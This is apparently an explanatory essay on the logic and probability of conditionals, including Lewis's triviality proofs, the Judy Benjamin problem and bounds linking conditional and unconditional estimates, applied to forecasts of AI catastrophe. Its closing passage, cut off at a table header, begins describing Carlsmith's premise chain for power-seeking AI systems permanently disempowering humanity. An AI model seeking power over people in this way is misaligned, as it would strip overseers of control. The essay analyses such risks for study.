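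Of the ten red marbles, eight are spotted, so the conditional probability is 0.8. But you could also reason that a red marble would be spotted if it came from the first urn and plain if it came from the second, and that each urn has a 50% chance, which gives 0.5. The second calculation keeps each urn's chance at 50% even though a red marble is more likely to have come from the first. Boylan and Mandelkern don't think this calculation is a mistake. It is closer to the causal question of what would happen if someone made the marble red. A forecaster who interprets "if" that way may give a different number from one who reads it as "given that we learn".

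### Lewis's proof

Stalnaker's thesis might still be true of some statement that nobody has thought of yet. Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, ruled this out for nearly all cases. Write X→Y for "if X, then Y", whatever it turns out to state. The proof needs these assumptions:

- X→Y has a fixed meaning. It is an ordinary statement, true or false in each possible future, and says the same thing whatever the speaker knows.
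- The equation P(X→Y) = P(Y|X) holds for every reasonable set of credences that gives X a probability above zero.
- Learning keeps credences reasonable. Someone who learns E for certain should replace each credence with the corresponding probability given E, a method called conditionalization, and the new credences are reasonable too.
- The usual rules of probability apply to X→Y.
- X is compatible with both Y and not-Y, so "X and Y" and "X and not-Y" have probabilities above zero.

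Here is the proof.

1. P(X→Y) = P(X→Y|Y) × P(Y) + P(X→Y|not-Y) × P(not-Y). This is the law of total probability, applied to X→Y.
2. P(X→Y|Y) = 1. Suppose you learn that Y is true. Your new credences are reasonable, so the equation applies to them: your new credence in X→Y is your new credence in Y given X. You are now certain of Y, so that is 1.
3. P(X→Y|not-Y) = 0. Suppose instead that you learn that Y is false. By the same reasoning, your credence in X→Y is your new credence in Y given X, which is now 0.
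4. P(X→Y) = 1 × P(Y) + 0 × P(not-Y) = P(Y), from putting steps 2 and 3 into step 1.
5. P(Y|X) = P(Y), since the equation also says that P(X→Y) = P(Y|X).

So the probability of a catastrophe would be the same whether or not we suppose that the trend continues. In the running example, 0.30 would have to equal 0.17. Boylan and Mandelkern give the example "If the car crashes, the airbag will go off", which should be very probable even though the airbag will probably never go off.

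Lewis called this a triviality result because the assumptions can hold together only in trivial cases, such as credences that give positive probability to at most two incompatible possibilities. A forecast about a trend and a catastrophe involves more than two, unlike a forecast about a single coin flip.

The 100 futures illustrate the problem. For X→Y to have a probability of 0.30, it must be true in 30 of them. If we count it as true when the trend continues and a catastrophe follows, and false when the trend continues without one, that accounts for 15 of the 30. The trend must stop in the other 15. Only two of all the futures in which the trend stops contain a catastrophe, so X→Y must be true in at least 13 futures with no catastrophe.

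Suppose the forecaster then learns that there will be no catastrophe, which leaves 83 futures. The conditional probability of a catastrophe drops to zero. But X→Y is still true in at least 13 of the 83 futures, so its probability is at least 13/83, or about 16%. The futures in which the trend stops don't affect the conditional probability, but any ordinary statement must be true or false in those futures too.

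### Proofs that assume less

One could object that nobody ever learns only that there was no catastrophe, since real evidence is much more specific. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, accepted this and gave a proof that assumes only that the person learns one item from a finite list of detailed possibilities, exactly one of which is true.

Another objection is that sensible people are never certain of their evidence. Lewis therefore also proved the result for Richard Jeffrey's method of updating on uncertain evidence. In this method, evidence raises the credence in Y to some value below 1 and leaves all credences conditional on Y and on not-Y unchanged.

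The running example shows why this doesn't help. If evidence raises the forecaster's credence in a catastrophe (Y) from 0.17 to 0.5 and then 0.9, P(Y|X) rises from 0.30 to 0.68 and then 0.95. Under Jeffrey's method, the probability of any ordinary statement must change linearly with the credence in Y. A straight line through the first two values would reach 1.13 at a credence of 0.9, but a probability can't exceed 1.

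In 1989, Alan Hájek gave a proof that doesn't involve learning. If there are 100 equally likely futures, and the trend continues in 30 of them and a catastrophe follows in 10 of those 30, then P(Y|X) is 1/3. But any statement that is true or false in each future must have a probability that is a whole number of hundredths, so no such statement can have a probability of 1/3.

Richard Bradley's proof uses only a weak consequence of the equation, which is that someone who is certain Y is false but thinks X is possible must give X→Y zero probability. Even this requirement causes trouble for ordinary statements. If X→Y can be true in one future where the catastrophe Y doesn't happen, and X can be true in another such future, a person could rule out every future except those two. They would be certain that Y is false and unsure whether X is true, yet would still give X→Y a positive probability,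 which violates the requirement.

The assumption that "if X, then Y" has a fixed meaning is harder to remove. Lewis's proofs need it because they compare credences before and after learning, and the meaning could change in between. Stalnaker proved in 1974 that, given his own logic of conditionals, the equation can't hold for every pair of statements even within a single set of credences. The pairs for which it fails have conditions that themselves contain conditionals. Dorr and Mandelkern, who describe this history, add further limits of the same kind.

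### Replies to the proof

Adams and Edgington conclude that "if X, then Y" doesn't state anything that could be true or false. To assert it is to assert Y on the supposition that X, and Edgington (1986) argues, without relying on Lewis, that this is never equivalent to asserting some other statement outright. If you are certain that "X and not Y" is false, but not that X is false, you should be certain that if X, then Y. You can also think that both X and "if X, then Y" are unlikely. No statement fits both judgments. A statement that is true in every future in which X is false can't be improbable when X is improbable. If a statement is false in some of those futures, ruling out "X and not Y" isn't enough to make it certain.

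This view fits how forecasters work, since they give a probability for Y supposing X and seldom ask whether the conditional itself is true. But people do call some conditionals true. Égré and colleagues give the example "if it rains, the match will be cancelled", which seems to have been true when it rains and the match is cancelled. The view also doesn't explain how "if" works inside longer sentences, which Adams's followers mostly have to paraphrase.

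Bas van Fraassen and Andrew Bacon keep the equation by letting the meaning of a conditional depend on the speaker's evidence. To apply van Fraassen's 1976 construction to the 100 futures, we draw one at random as the actual future. If the trend stops in it, we put it back and draw again until we reach a future in which the trend continues. The conditional counts as true if that future contains a catastrophe. The first draw contributes 0.15 to the conditional's probability, the second 0.5 × 0.15, the third 0.25 × 0.15, and so on, for a total of 0.30.

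Once the forecaster learns that there will be no catastrophe, the later draws have to leave out futures that contain one. The same words then express a different statement, so step 3 of Lewis's proof no longer works. Lewis said in 1986 that his arguments don't apply to this view. Suppose, though, that we wonder whether Bob is home if Ann isn't, and then learn that at least one of them is home. The view oddly implies that we are now thinking a new thought. Edgington thinks it is more natural to say that we have become confident of the same one.

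Frank Jackson replies that "if X, then Y" is a material conditional with a special rule about when to assert it. An older defense, which Jackson (1979) calls "Assert the stronger instead of the weaker", was that people who believe a material conditional only because they think X is false should say that X is false instead. Jackson's own rule requires that the speaker would still believe the conditional on the supposition that X is true. The forecaster's credence of 0.65 in "either the trend stops, or there is a catastrophe" drops to 0.30 on the supposition that the trend continues, so by this rule the forecaster shouldn't assert the conditional. Lewis came to prefer Jackson's theory to his own earlier version of the material reading.

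Timothy Williamson also defends the material reading, using a case about two engineers at a damaged nuclear plant. Each sees a different warning light. If the detector is working, both lights are red when the core is overheating and green when it isn't. If the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. East sees red and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is overheating." West sees green and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is not overheating." Both reason well, and a controller who trusts them both can conclude that the detector is broken. The material reading explains this because it allows both reports to be true, but only if the detector is broken.

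The same inference would be a mistake with uncertain forecasts. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe given that the trend continues at 30% and another puts it at 60%, their disagreement doesn't make the trend less likely to continue. In any case, Jackson and Edgington would both use the conditional probability to measure how acceptable the forecaster's claim is, so an author can report the same number under either theory.

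A fourth approach, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, adds a third possibility besides true and false. A conditional is true if X and Y are both true, false if X is true and Y is false, and void if X is false, like a bet that is called off. Its probability is its chance of being true given that it isn't void, which here is 15 ÷ (15 + 35), or 0.30. Égré and colleagues have built a full logic on this idea. In the 2026 blog post *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, Schwarz explains that the triviality results don't apply to this approach because its "probabilities" don't follow the usual rules, so Lewis's first step can't be made.

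The difficulty is how to define "and". On de Finetti's rule, "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. Then "if it's dry we'll go to the beach, and if it rains we'll go to the cinema" can never be true, because one of its two conditionals is always void. Égré and colleagues avoid this with a rule from William Cooper, on which a void part drops out and the other part decides. But Schwarz points out that under this rule, joining a conditional to something trivially true turns it into a material conditional. Adding "2 + 2 = 4, and" to the start of "if the trend continues, there will be a catastrophe" raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.65.

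In a related approach, a conditional whose condition fails gets the value P(Y|X) instead of being void. In the running example, the average value is 0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition* (2026) uses a theory of this kind to handle conditionals inside conditionals without triviality. The approach also gives the wrong value to some conditionals joined by "and". Suppose a prize is in one of two urns and you must pick one. "The prize is mine if I choose the left urn, and it's also mine if I choose the right one" should get zero, but this approach gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

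Bradley's more complicated theory also gives zero for the urns. Bradley evaluates a conditional at a pair of worlds, the actual one and the one that would be actual if X were true, and can assign different probabilities to different pairs. Bradley's conditionals are not ordinary statements either, and credences in them don't change by conditionalization.

Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that Lewis's proof relies on an implausibly strong idea of what makes something a requirement of rationality, which Lewis later gave up in other contexts. Lewis also found that the probability of Stalnaker's conditional equals the probability of its "then" part after imaging on its "if" part. Imaging moves the probability of each future in which the trend stops to the most similar future in which it continues, whereas conditional probability discards the futures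 in which the trend stops and scales up the rest. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) contributes to work on imaging.

These theories mostly agree about a simple conditional and disagree about compounds. Consider "If the trend continues there will be a catastrophe, and if it stops there will be a catastrophe". The forecaster gives the two parts conditional probabilities of 0.30 and 0.04. The theories then give the whole sentence these probabilities:

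| Theory | Probability of the whole sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Material conditional | 0.17 |
| Third value, with de Finetti's "and" | 0 |
| Third value, with Cooper's "and" | 0.17 |
| Value P(Y given X) when the condition fails | 0.012 |
| Bradley's pairs of worlds, extended to two conditions | Between 0 and 0.04, depending on further judgments |
| Adams and Edgington | None, unless someone paraphrases it |

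An author who publishes one number for that sentence has told readers very little. Publishing 0.30 and 0.04 separately avoids the problem.

### Working with conditional probabilities

Lewis's result rules out treating "if X, then Y" as an ordinary event whose probability always equals the conditional probability of Y given X. Calculations with conditional probabilities still work as before.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer, building on an idea of Lewis's, offers a useful way to read the forecaster's sentence. On her account, an "if" clause restricts another expression in the sentence, such as "usually", "must" or "there is a 30% chance". "If the trend continues" picks out the futures to count, and "30%" is the share of those futures that contain a catastrophe. On this reading, the sentence doesn't assign a probability of 30% to a conditional statement. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals*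 argues that triviality results are as much a problem for Kratzer's theory as for any other. Her reading still works well as a guide to writing probability claims, because the expression that "if" restricts is written out in them.

Denying a conditional forecast means keeping the condition and denying the outcome. If there is a 30% chance of catastrophe given that the trend continues, there is a 70% chance of no catastrophe given that it continues. On the material reading, denying "if the trend continues, catastrophe follows" would instead mean asserting that the trend will continue and catastrophe won't follow, which has a probability of only 0.35 in the example. A critic who rejects the statement would then have to claim that the trend will continue, even though they may well expect it to stop.

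The chance that the trend continues and a catastrophe follows is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Replacing the conditional probability, 0.30, with the material conditional's probability, 0.65, would give 0.325. That is too high because the 0.65 includes the 0.5 chance that the trend stops.

You can safely infer "if not Y, then not X" from "if X, then Y" only when the original conditional is certain. *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition* studies a rule whose simplest form is that if P(Y|X) is 1 and P(Y) is below 1, then P(not-X|not-Y) is 1. When P(Y|X) is slightly below 1, P(not-X|not-Y) can be much lower. Suppose you are 90% sure that a company is training a dangerous system, and you expect an alarming incident with a probability of 90% if it is and 50% if it isn't. If no incident happens, the probability that the company isn't training a dangerous system is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.09), or about 36%.

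Chaining conditionals can also fail. In Adams's example, if Jones wins the election, Brown will very likely resign immediately afterward, and if Brown dies before the election, Jones will very likely win. It doesn't follow that if Brown dies before the election, Brown will resign. The same can happen with "if the trend continues, AI will take over most AI research" and "if AI takes over most AI research, catastrophe is likely". The second claim might be based mainly on futures in which AI takes over most AI research without the trend continuing. The probability required is that of a catastrophe given both that the trend continues and that AI takes over most AI research.

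A conditional inside another conditional can be written as one conditional probability that combines both conditions. "If the trend continues, then if there are no safeguards, there will be a catastrophe" becomes P(Y|X and Z), where Z is "there are no safeguards". In the running example, this is the same 47% as before, or 14 catastrophes in 30 futures.

Someone who accepts that figure and expects the trend to continue can't just drop the first condition. Suppose the 50 futures in which the trend stops also have no safeguards. Then 80 futures have no safeguards, and 14 + 2 = 16 of them contain a catastrophe, so P(Y|Z) is 20%, less than half of 47%.

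Vann McGee made this point in 1985 with the US presidential election of 1980. Ronald Reagan and John Anderson were the only Republicans in the race, and Jimmy Carter was the Democrat. Boylan and Mandelkern give Reagan a 70% chance, Carter 25% and Anderson 5%. It is certain that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. A Republican win is 75% likely. But the chance that Anderson wins if Reagan doesn't is only 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 17%, because Carter would probably win instead. With its two conditions combined, the certain claim is P(Anderson wins|a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't) = 1. This notation makes it easier to see that a probable Republican win doesn't make P(Anderson wins|Reagan doesn't) high.

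Claims are harder to translate when the condition itself contains a conditional. For example, "If a catastrophe follows if the trend continues, governments will regret not acting" can't be translated into a conditional probability of ordinary events. Dorr and Mandelkern discuss a similar example about a party. John will very likely go, but he can't stand Liam and would almost certainly stay home if Liam went. Suppose that Liam will go if John goes. It then seems quite unlikely that John will go, yet van Fraassen's construction gives this the same high probability as John going at all.

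The best remedy is to replace the inner conditional with the fact that would make it hold. Allan Gibbard's example "If it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile", said of a glass, is easy to understand because we can guess that fact. In an argument about AI, the author has to supply it, for example by changing the inner conditional to "if current methods can't keep more capable systems under control". That statement can be true or false, and people can give it a probability.

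## Checking the conditional estimate against the unconditional one

Someone who is confident that a catastrophe will follow if the capability trend continues can still think a catastrophe is unlikely, but only if they also think the trend is unlikely to continue.

### How far one estimate limits the other

As before, X is "the capability trend continues to 2030" and Y is "an AI catastrophe by 2040". An author who gives P(X) and P(Y|X) has left out only one of the numbers needed to calculate P(Y), which is the risk if the trend stops, P(Y|not-X). That number can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting those two extremes into the law of total probability gives the lowest and highest values that P(Y) can have:

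P(X) × P(Y|X) ≤ P(Y) ≤ P(X) × P(Y|X) + 1 − P(X)

Suppose P(Y|X) is 0.9 and P(X) is 0.2, where X is the trend continuing and Y is a catastrophe. Of 100 equally likely futures, the trend continues in 20, and 18 of those contain a catastrophe. Anywhere from 0 to 80 of the other futures could also contain one, so P(Y) can be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98.

The limits are always 1 − P(X) apart, so the range is narrow only when the condition is likely. If P(X) and P(Y|X) are both 0.9, P(Y) must be between 0.81 and 0.91. Inferring "Y" from "if X, then Y" and "X" is called modus ponens, and *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* gives the same limits for it when both premises are uncertain. *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (2017) proves that these limits also apply when "X" is itself a conditional.

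Ernest Adams had a rougher version that people can work out in their heads. A statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* explains that in a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.2, so P(Y) is at least 0.8. The exact minimum is 0.81.

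### Running the check backwards

The lower limit also means that someone who gives P(Y|X) and P(Y) can assign P(X) a value of at most P(Y) ÷ P(Y|X). If they put the risk of catastrophe at 90% given that the trend continues, and at 5% overall, P(X) can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.056. If they also put the risk at 1% when the trend stops, P(X) has to be about 0.045.

| Overall risk, P(Y) | Highest P(X) if P(Y given X) = 0.3 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.9 |
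| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.222 |

A person in the middle row of the last column is at least 94% confident that the trend will stop. That is a bold forecast about investment, chip supply and politics. It needs its own evidence, even if the author has written only about what happens when the trend continues.

The same inequality limits P(Y|X) when P(X) and P(Y) are given. If P(X) is 0.5 and P(Y) is 0.17, then P(X and Y) is at most 0.17, and P(Y|X) is at most 0.34. A critic who accepts both numbers can't consistently claim that P(Y|X) is 0.9. The forecaster's 0.30 is close to the maximum because the forecaster assigns nearly all the probability of catastrophe to futures where the trend continues.

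When three numbers fail the check, at least one of them has to change. The arithmetic doesn't tell us which.

### Declining to estimate P(X)

Suppose a speaker says that P(Y|X) is 0.9 but refuses to estimate P(X). Their estimate still implies that a continued trend with a catastrophe is nine times as likely as a continued trend without one, and that P(Y) is at least nine-tenths of P(X), whatever P(X) is. So they can't agree both with a colleague who gives the trend a 50% chance of continuing and with another who puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 10%.

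People who make a claim conditional on a trend continuing (Y) aren't committed to any value of P(Y). They haven't said that the trend is likely to continue, or that stopping it would be safe. Strictly speaking, they could think the trend has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing, though it would then be misleading to publish the claim as a warning without saying so.

Most people who decline to give a number still have an inexact opinion. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* points out that a person pressed for a number may produce an arbitrary one, and that it's hard to see what could make someone's credence 0.356 rather than 0.357. A set of probability functions can represent a vague opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact credences and together represent one person's beliefs. The committee's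 lowest and highest credences in a claim are that person's lower and upper probabilities for it.

In the running example, suppose the committee members' estimates of P(X) range from 0.2 to 0.8, but they all agree that the risk is 0.3 if the trend continues and 0.04 if it stops. The overall risk is then 0.04 + 0.26 × P(X), which ranges from 0.092 to 0.248. The table compares this range with what readers can work out when the forecaster leaves out other numbers.

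| P(X) | P(Y given not-X) | Range for P(Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 exactly |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.092 to 0.248 |
| Not given | 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| 0.5 | Not given | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | Not given | 0.06 to 0.86 |

Leaving out P(X), the probability that the trend continues, matters less here than leaving out the risk if the trend stops. An engineer who has no view on P(X) can still tell readers a good deal by giving both conditional risks, which readers can combine with their own P(X) to estimate the overall risk. Authors who argue from a trend rarely give the risk if it stops.

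### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to argue that credences should obey these limits. On this approach, a credence of 0.2 is a willingness to buy or sell, for 20 cents, a bet that pays $1. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone with a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial will pay $1.02 for two bets that together pay exactly $1.

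Now take someone with P(X) = 0.2, P(Y|X) = 0.9 and P(Y) = 0.05, which is below the minimum of 0.18. By their own credences, these three bets are all fair:

- They sell, for $5, a bet that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe.
- They buy, for $90, a bet that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with a refund if the trend stops.
- They buy, for $18, a bet that pays $90 if the trend continues.

| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
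| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend continues, catastrophe | −$95 | +$10 | +$72 | −$13 |
| Trend continues, no catastrophe | +$5 | −$90 | +$72 | −$13 |
| Trend stops, catastrophe | −$95 | $0 | −$18 | −$113 |
| Trend stops, no catastrophe | +$5 | $0 | −$18 | −$13 |

The guaranteed loss is $13 because 5% is 13 percentage points below 18%. A similar set of bets on no catastrophe gives the upper limit. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, extends the argument to how credences should change over time, using three wagers, one made later than the others.

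The Dutch book argument assumes that a person who won't buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, de Finetti made this part of his definition of coherence, C.A.B. Smith questioned it in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a theory without it. The assumption is reasonable when people know the odds. Seamus Bradley's *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) describes an urn with 30 red and 70 yellow marbles, where a reasonable person should pay up to 70% of the prize for a bet on yellow. If they didn't know how many marbles were yellow, they might reasonably refuse to take either side at 70%. Similarly, someone whose P(X) runs from 0.2 to 0.8 could buy a bet that pays $1 if X happens for up to 20 cents, sell one for 80 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between.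 Refusing does not by itself expose them to a Dutch book.

The "sure loss" also isn't guaranteed when the bets are on a catastrophe. Whoever sells the first bet above won't have to pay if everyone dies, and even in a smaller catastrophe, $100 might be worth much less than it is now.

These are good reasons not to treat a forecaster's credences as prices, but they don't weaken the limits much, because the limits also follow from counting. If 18 of 100 futures contain both a continued trend and a catastrophe, at least 18 contain a catastrophe.

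### The Future Fund's figures

The Future Fund was a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its estimates of the risk from AI. The announcement gave three figures, which were the personal credences of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund:

- a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential because it loses control of AGI, given that someone develops AGI by 2070
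- a 20% chance of AGI by January 1, 2043
- a 60% chance of AGI by January 1, 2100

Beckstead called such figures fair betting odds, meaning the fund would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against at those odds. This is de Finetti's assumption about buying and selling. According to the announcement, the figures were not supported by detailed models and strong empirical regularities.

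To check the 15% against an unconditional risk, we need the probability of AGI by 2070, which the fund didn't publish. That probability can't be lower than the 20% for 2043 or higher than the 60% for 2100. The probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to a catastrophe is therefore between 3% (0.15 × 0.2) and 9% (0.15 × 0.6).

Beckstead's description of his views narrows this down. He said his probability for the arrival of AGI was spread over the years to 2100 in roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much weight at the start as at the end, plus a long tail after 2100. Taken literally, this is a straight line that falls by half between September 2022 and 2100, scaled so that the area under it is 60%. It gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, which matches the published figure, and about a 41% chance by 2070. The probability of AGI by 2070 followed by a catastrophe is then 0.15 × 0.41,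 or about 6%.

The only risk to add to the 6% is from AGI that arrives after 2070, because this kind of catastrophe can't happen without AGI. The fund defined AGI to include any AI that caused human extinction. The general upper limit of 65%, which adds the full 59% chance of no AGI by 2070, is therefore far too high. The line gives AGI a 19% chance of arriving between 2070 and 2100, so the total risk from AGI developed before 2100 is between 6% and 25%. It is 9% if later AGI is exactly as dangerous as earlier AGI.

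Multiplying the two most prominent figures, 15% and 20%, gives 3%. This may not be the unconditional risk from AGI developed by 2043, because the 15% is an average over all arrival dates up to 2070. If the conditional risk were 25% for AGI developed by 2043 and between 5% and 6% for later AGI, the average would still be 15%, but the unconditional risk from AGI by 2043 would be 20% × 25%, or 5%.

The mismatch between the dates also affected the prizes. An entrant who persuaded the fund to raise its estimate for AGI by 2043 from 20% to 45% would have won $500,000. Even if the 15% conditional estimate had stayed the same, the minimum probability of AGI by 2070 followed by a catastrophe would have risen from 3% to about 7%.

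FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. Its questions were again the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of a catastrophe given AGI by 2070, so anyone who answered only those two left the same gap. The 2022 figures are one funder's estimates from two months before the release of ChatGPT, so quoting them as a current estimate would be a mistake.

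### The Judy Benjamin problem

So far we have held P(X) fixed while comparing it with other numbers. Suppose a reader accepts a conditional claim from someone they trust. Should that make them more or less confident that the condition will hold?

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (Van Fraassen, 1981) presents the best-known test case, using a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. The area is divided into Blue territory (her own side) and Red territory, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Then an officer radios that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters Company area. She learns nothing else. How likely should she now think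 it is that she is in Blue territory?

Nearly everyone answers 1/2, since the officer told her nothing about that. Van Fraassen showed that a popular rule for changing credences gives a different answer. The rule is to adopt the credences that fit the message and differ as little as possible from the old ones. The difference is measured by relative information, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is calculated by multiplying each possibility's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then adding up the results.

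Judy has to change the split within Red from 50:50 to 75:25. By this measure, that change counts for more the more probable Red is, so she can make the total smaller by moving some probability from Red to Blue. Moving too much would be a large change in itself. The smallest total comes from these credences:

| Area | Before | Least-change rule | Intuitive answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, Second Company | 0.25 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
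| Red, Headquarters Company | 0.25 | 0.351 | 0.375 |
| Blue | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.5 |

If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue would have risen to about 0.58. As his figure approaches 1, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seems to be indulging in "wishful thinking", since she becomes more confident that she isn't in Red the more danger she would be in if she were there.

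Peter Williams pointed out to van Fraassen that the limit of 2/3 makes sense. If the officer's figure is exactly 1, Judy learns that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. That leaves three equally likely quarters, two of them Blue. If certainty raises the probability of Blue to 2/3, it would be odd for near-certainty to leave it at 1/2. Van Fraassen came to think that this might justify the rule after all, and *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) also defends it.

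### Rival answers

In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern (2013) keep the probability of Blue at 1/2. They object that under the least-change rule, any figure in the message other than 1/2 makes Blue more probable. If Judy knew only that a message was coming and that its figure wouldn't be 1/2, she would apparently have to become more confident of Blue before hearing it. They treat the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, and consider what else headquarters might have said.

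A simpler case shows why this matters. Suppose headquarters would always have told Judy which area she was in if she was in Red, and would have been equally likely to name either area if she was in Blue. When she hears "Headquarters Company area", she can cross out the Red Second Company area and also half of the cases in which she is in Blue, because in those cases she would have heard the other message. Blue stays at 1/2 even though the message was certain. Williams's 2/3 is right if Judy simply finds out that she isn't in the Red Second Company area, but wrong if she hears a message of this kind.

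*A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn, 2009) also gives 1/2 as the answer, but only for cases in which the message has no bearing on the condition. For those cases it uses Adams conditioning, a rule that changes the conditional probability and keeps the probability of the condition fixed. In another of the paper's examples, Sarah plans to have drinks with her sister at a hotel. She learns that they can't if it rains, because a wedding party has booked the inside area. It would be silly for her to conclude that rain is less likely.

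In other cases, Douven and Romeijn think the condition should become less probable. Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate keeps her view about the shooting and becomes more confident that Henry isn't the robber. Douven and Romeijn think choosing the right rule for the occasion may be an art, with no further rule to settle the choice.

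In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) propose one rule for every case, which is to minimize the inverse divergence. This measure swaps the old and new credences in the formula. They argue that, of the measures they consider, only this one both agrees with standard updating methods and minimizes how inaccurate people should expect their new credences to be. The rule leaves the probability of the condition unchanged unless the conditional is certain, so Judy's answer is 1/2.

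To deal with cases like Kate's, they add a step before the calculation in which people decide what the message tells them about the condition. In their example, a scientist, Lena, learns that one of her theories makes an experimental result likely, when she had thought it made the result unlikely. She should become more confident in the theory if she already expects the result, become less confident if she expects it not to occur, and keep the same confidence if she has no opinion. They suggest a credence of 1/2 in the result as the dividing line, or a wider middle band for people who find that line arbitrary.

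### Hearing that catastrophe is likely if the trend continues

Imagine a reader who starts with the numbers in the running example. A trusted expert says, "If the trend continues, catastrophe is likely", and the reader takes this to mean that P(Y|X) is 0.9, not 0.3. The risk if the trend stops is still 0.04. The rules give these results:

| Rule | New P(X) | New P(Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the condition fixed, as for Judy and Sarah | 0.50 | 0.47 |
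| Least change, as van Fraassen calculated it | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Keep the outcome fixed, as for Kate | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The overall risk depends heavily on the choice of rule. It nearly triples in the first row but stays the same in the last, because there the reader has decided that the trend will almost certainly stop.

This reader should lower P(X) under Eva and colleagues' dividing line, because the reader's credence in a catastrophe was 0.17, which is below 1/2. The dividing line doesn't determine how far to lower it. Among values below 0.5, the closer P(X) is to 0.5, the less the reader's credences change, so no value gives the smallest change.

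Their dividing line also leaves out where the 0.17 came from. Lena knew from experience what to expect from the experiment, whatever she thought of her theories. This reader calculated 0.17 from the two conditional risks and P(X). One of those risks has turned out to be wrong, so the 0.17 no longer has any support and should rise. If the reader had separate evidence that there will be no catastrophe by 2040, the expert's claim would instead count against the trend continuing, as the inspector's did against Henry being the robber.

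For most readers, the first row is the best starting point. An expert on how AI systems fail usually has no special knowledge of whether the trend will continue. Lowering P(X) requires a reason beyond how terrible it would be if the trend continued, such as an expectation that governments will hear the same warning and stop the trend.

In *Conditionals and testimony*, Collins, Krzyżanowska and colleagues report ten experiments on how hearing an "if" sentence changes beliefs. In one, a speaker at a car dealership says, "If a car on this lot is a Mercedes, then it's black." People who read this gave a higher probability that a car there is black given that it's a Mercedes, and in a similar task the increase was larger when the speaker was an expert. The probability they gave to the condition itself didn't reliably change if it was moderate to begin with.

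Hearing a conditional statement did change people's confidence in its condition when the condition was improbable. People who were told that Lisa, a student at a liberal arts college, is working late in the library if she is majoring in astrophysics became more confident that she was majoring in astrophysics. Presumably they thought nobody would bring it up without a reason. When the condition was already very probable, hearing the statement from several speakers lowered people's confidence in the condition, but a speaker's expertise had no reliable effect.

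An author who warns about an unlikely trend may therefore make readers think it is more likely without giving any evidence that it is. The officer in van Fraassen's story avoided this by first admitting that he didn't know where Judy was. Authors can do the same by adding a sentence such as "I have no special knowledge of whether the trend will continue."

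## Breaking a catastrophe into conditional premises

The forecaster's 30% chance of a catastrophe if the capability trend continues combines several judgments. They might include how likely companies are to release AI systems with dangerous goals, and how likely people are to stop those systems in time. A reader who thinks 30% is too high can't tell which judgment to dispute. A premise chain separates the judgments into a list of premises that together lead to the outcome. Each premise gets its own probability, which assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

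### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used a chain of conditional premises to estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI by 2070. Philosophers still argue about the chain, and a group of superforecasters (generalist forecasters with strong records) later gave their own figures for it. The chain is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could gain from having power over people.

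The table gives his premises in simpler words. The short names come from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
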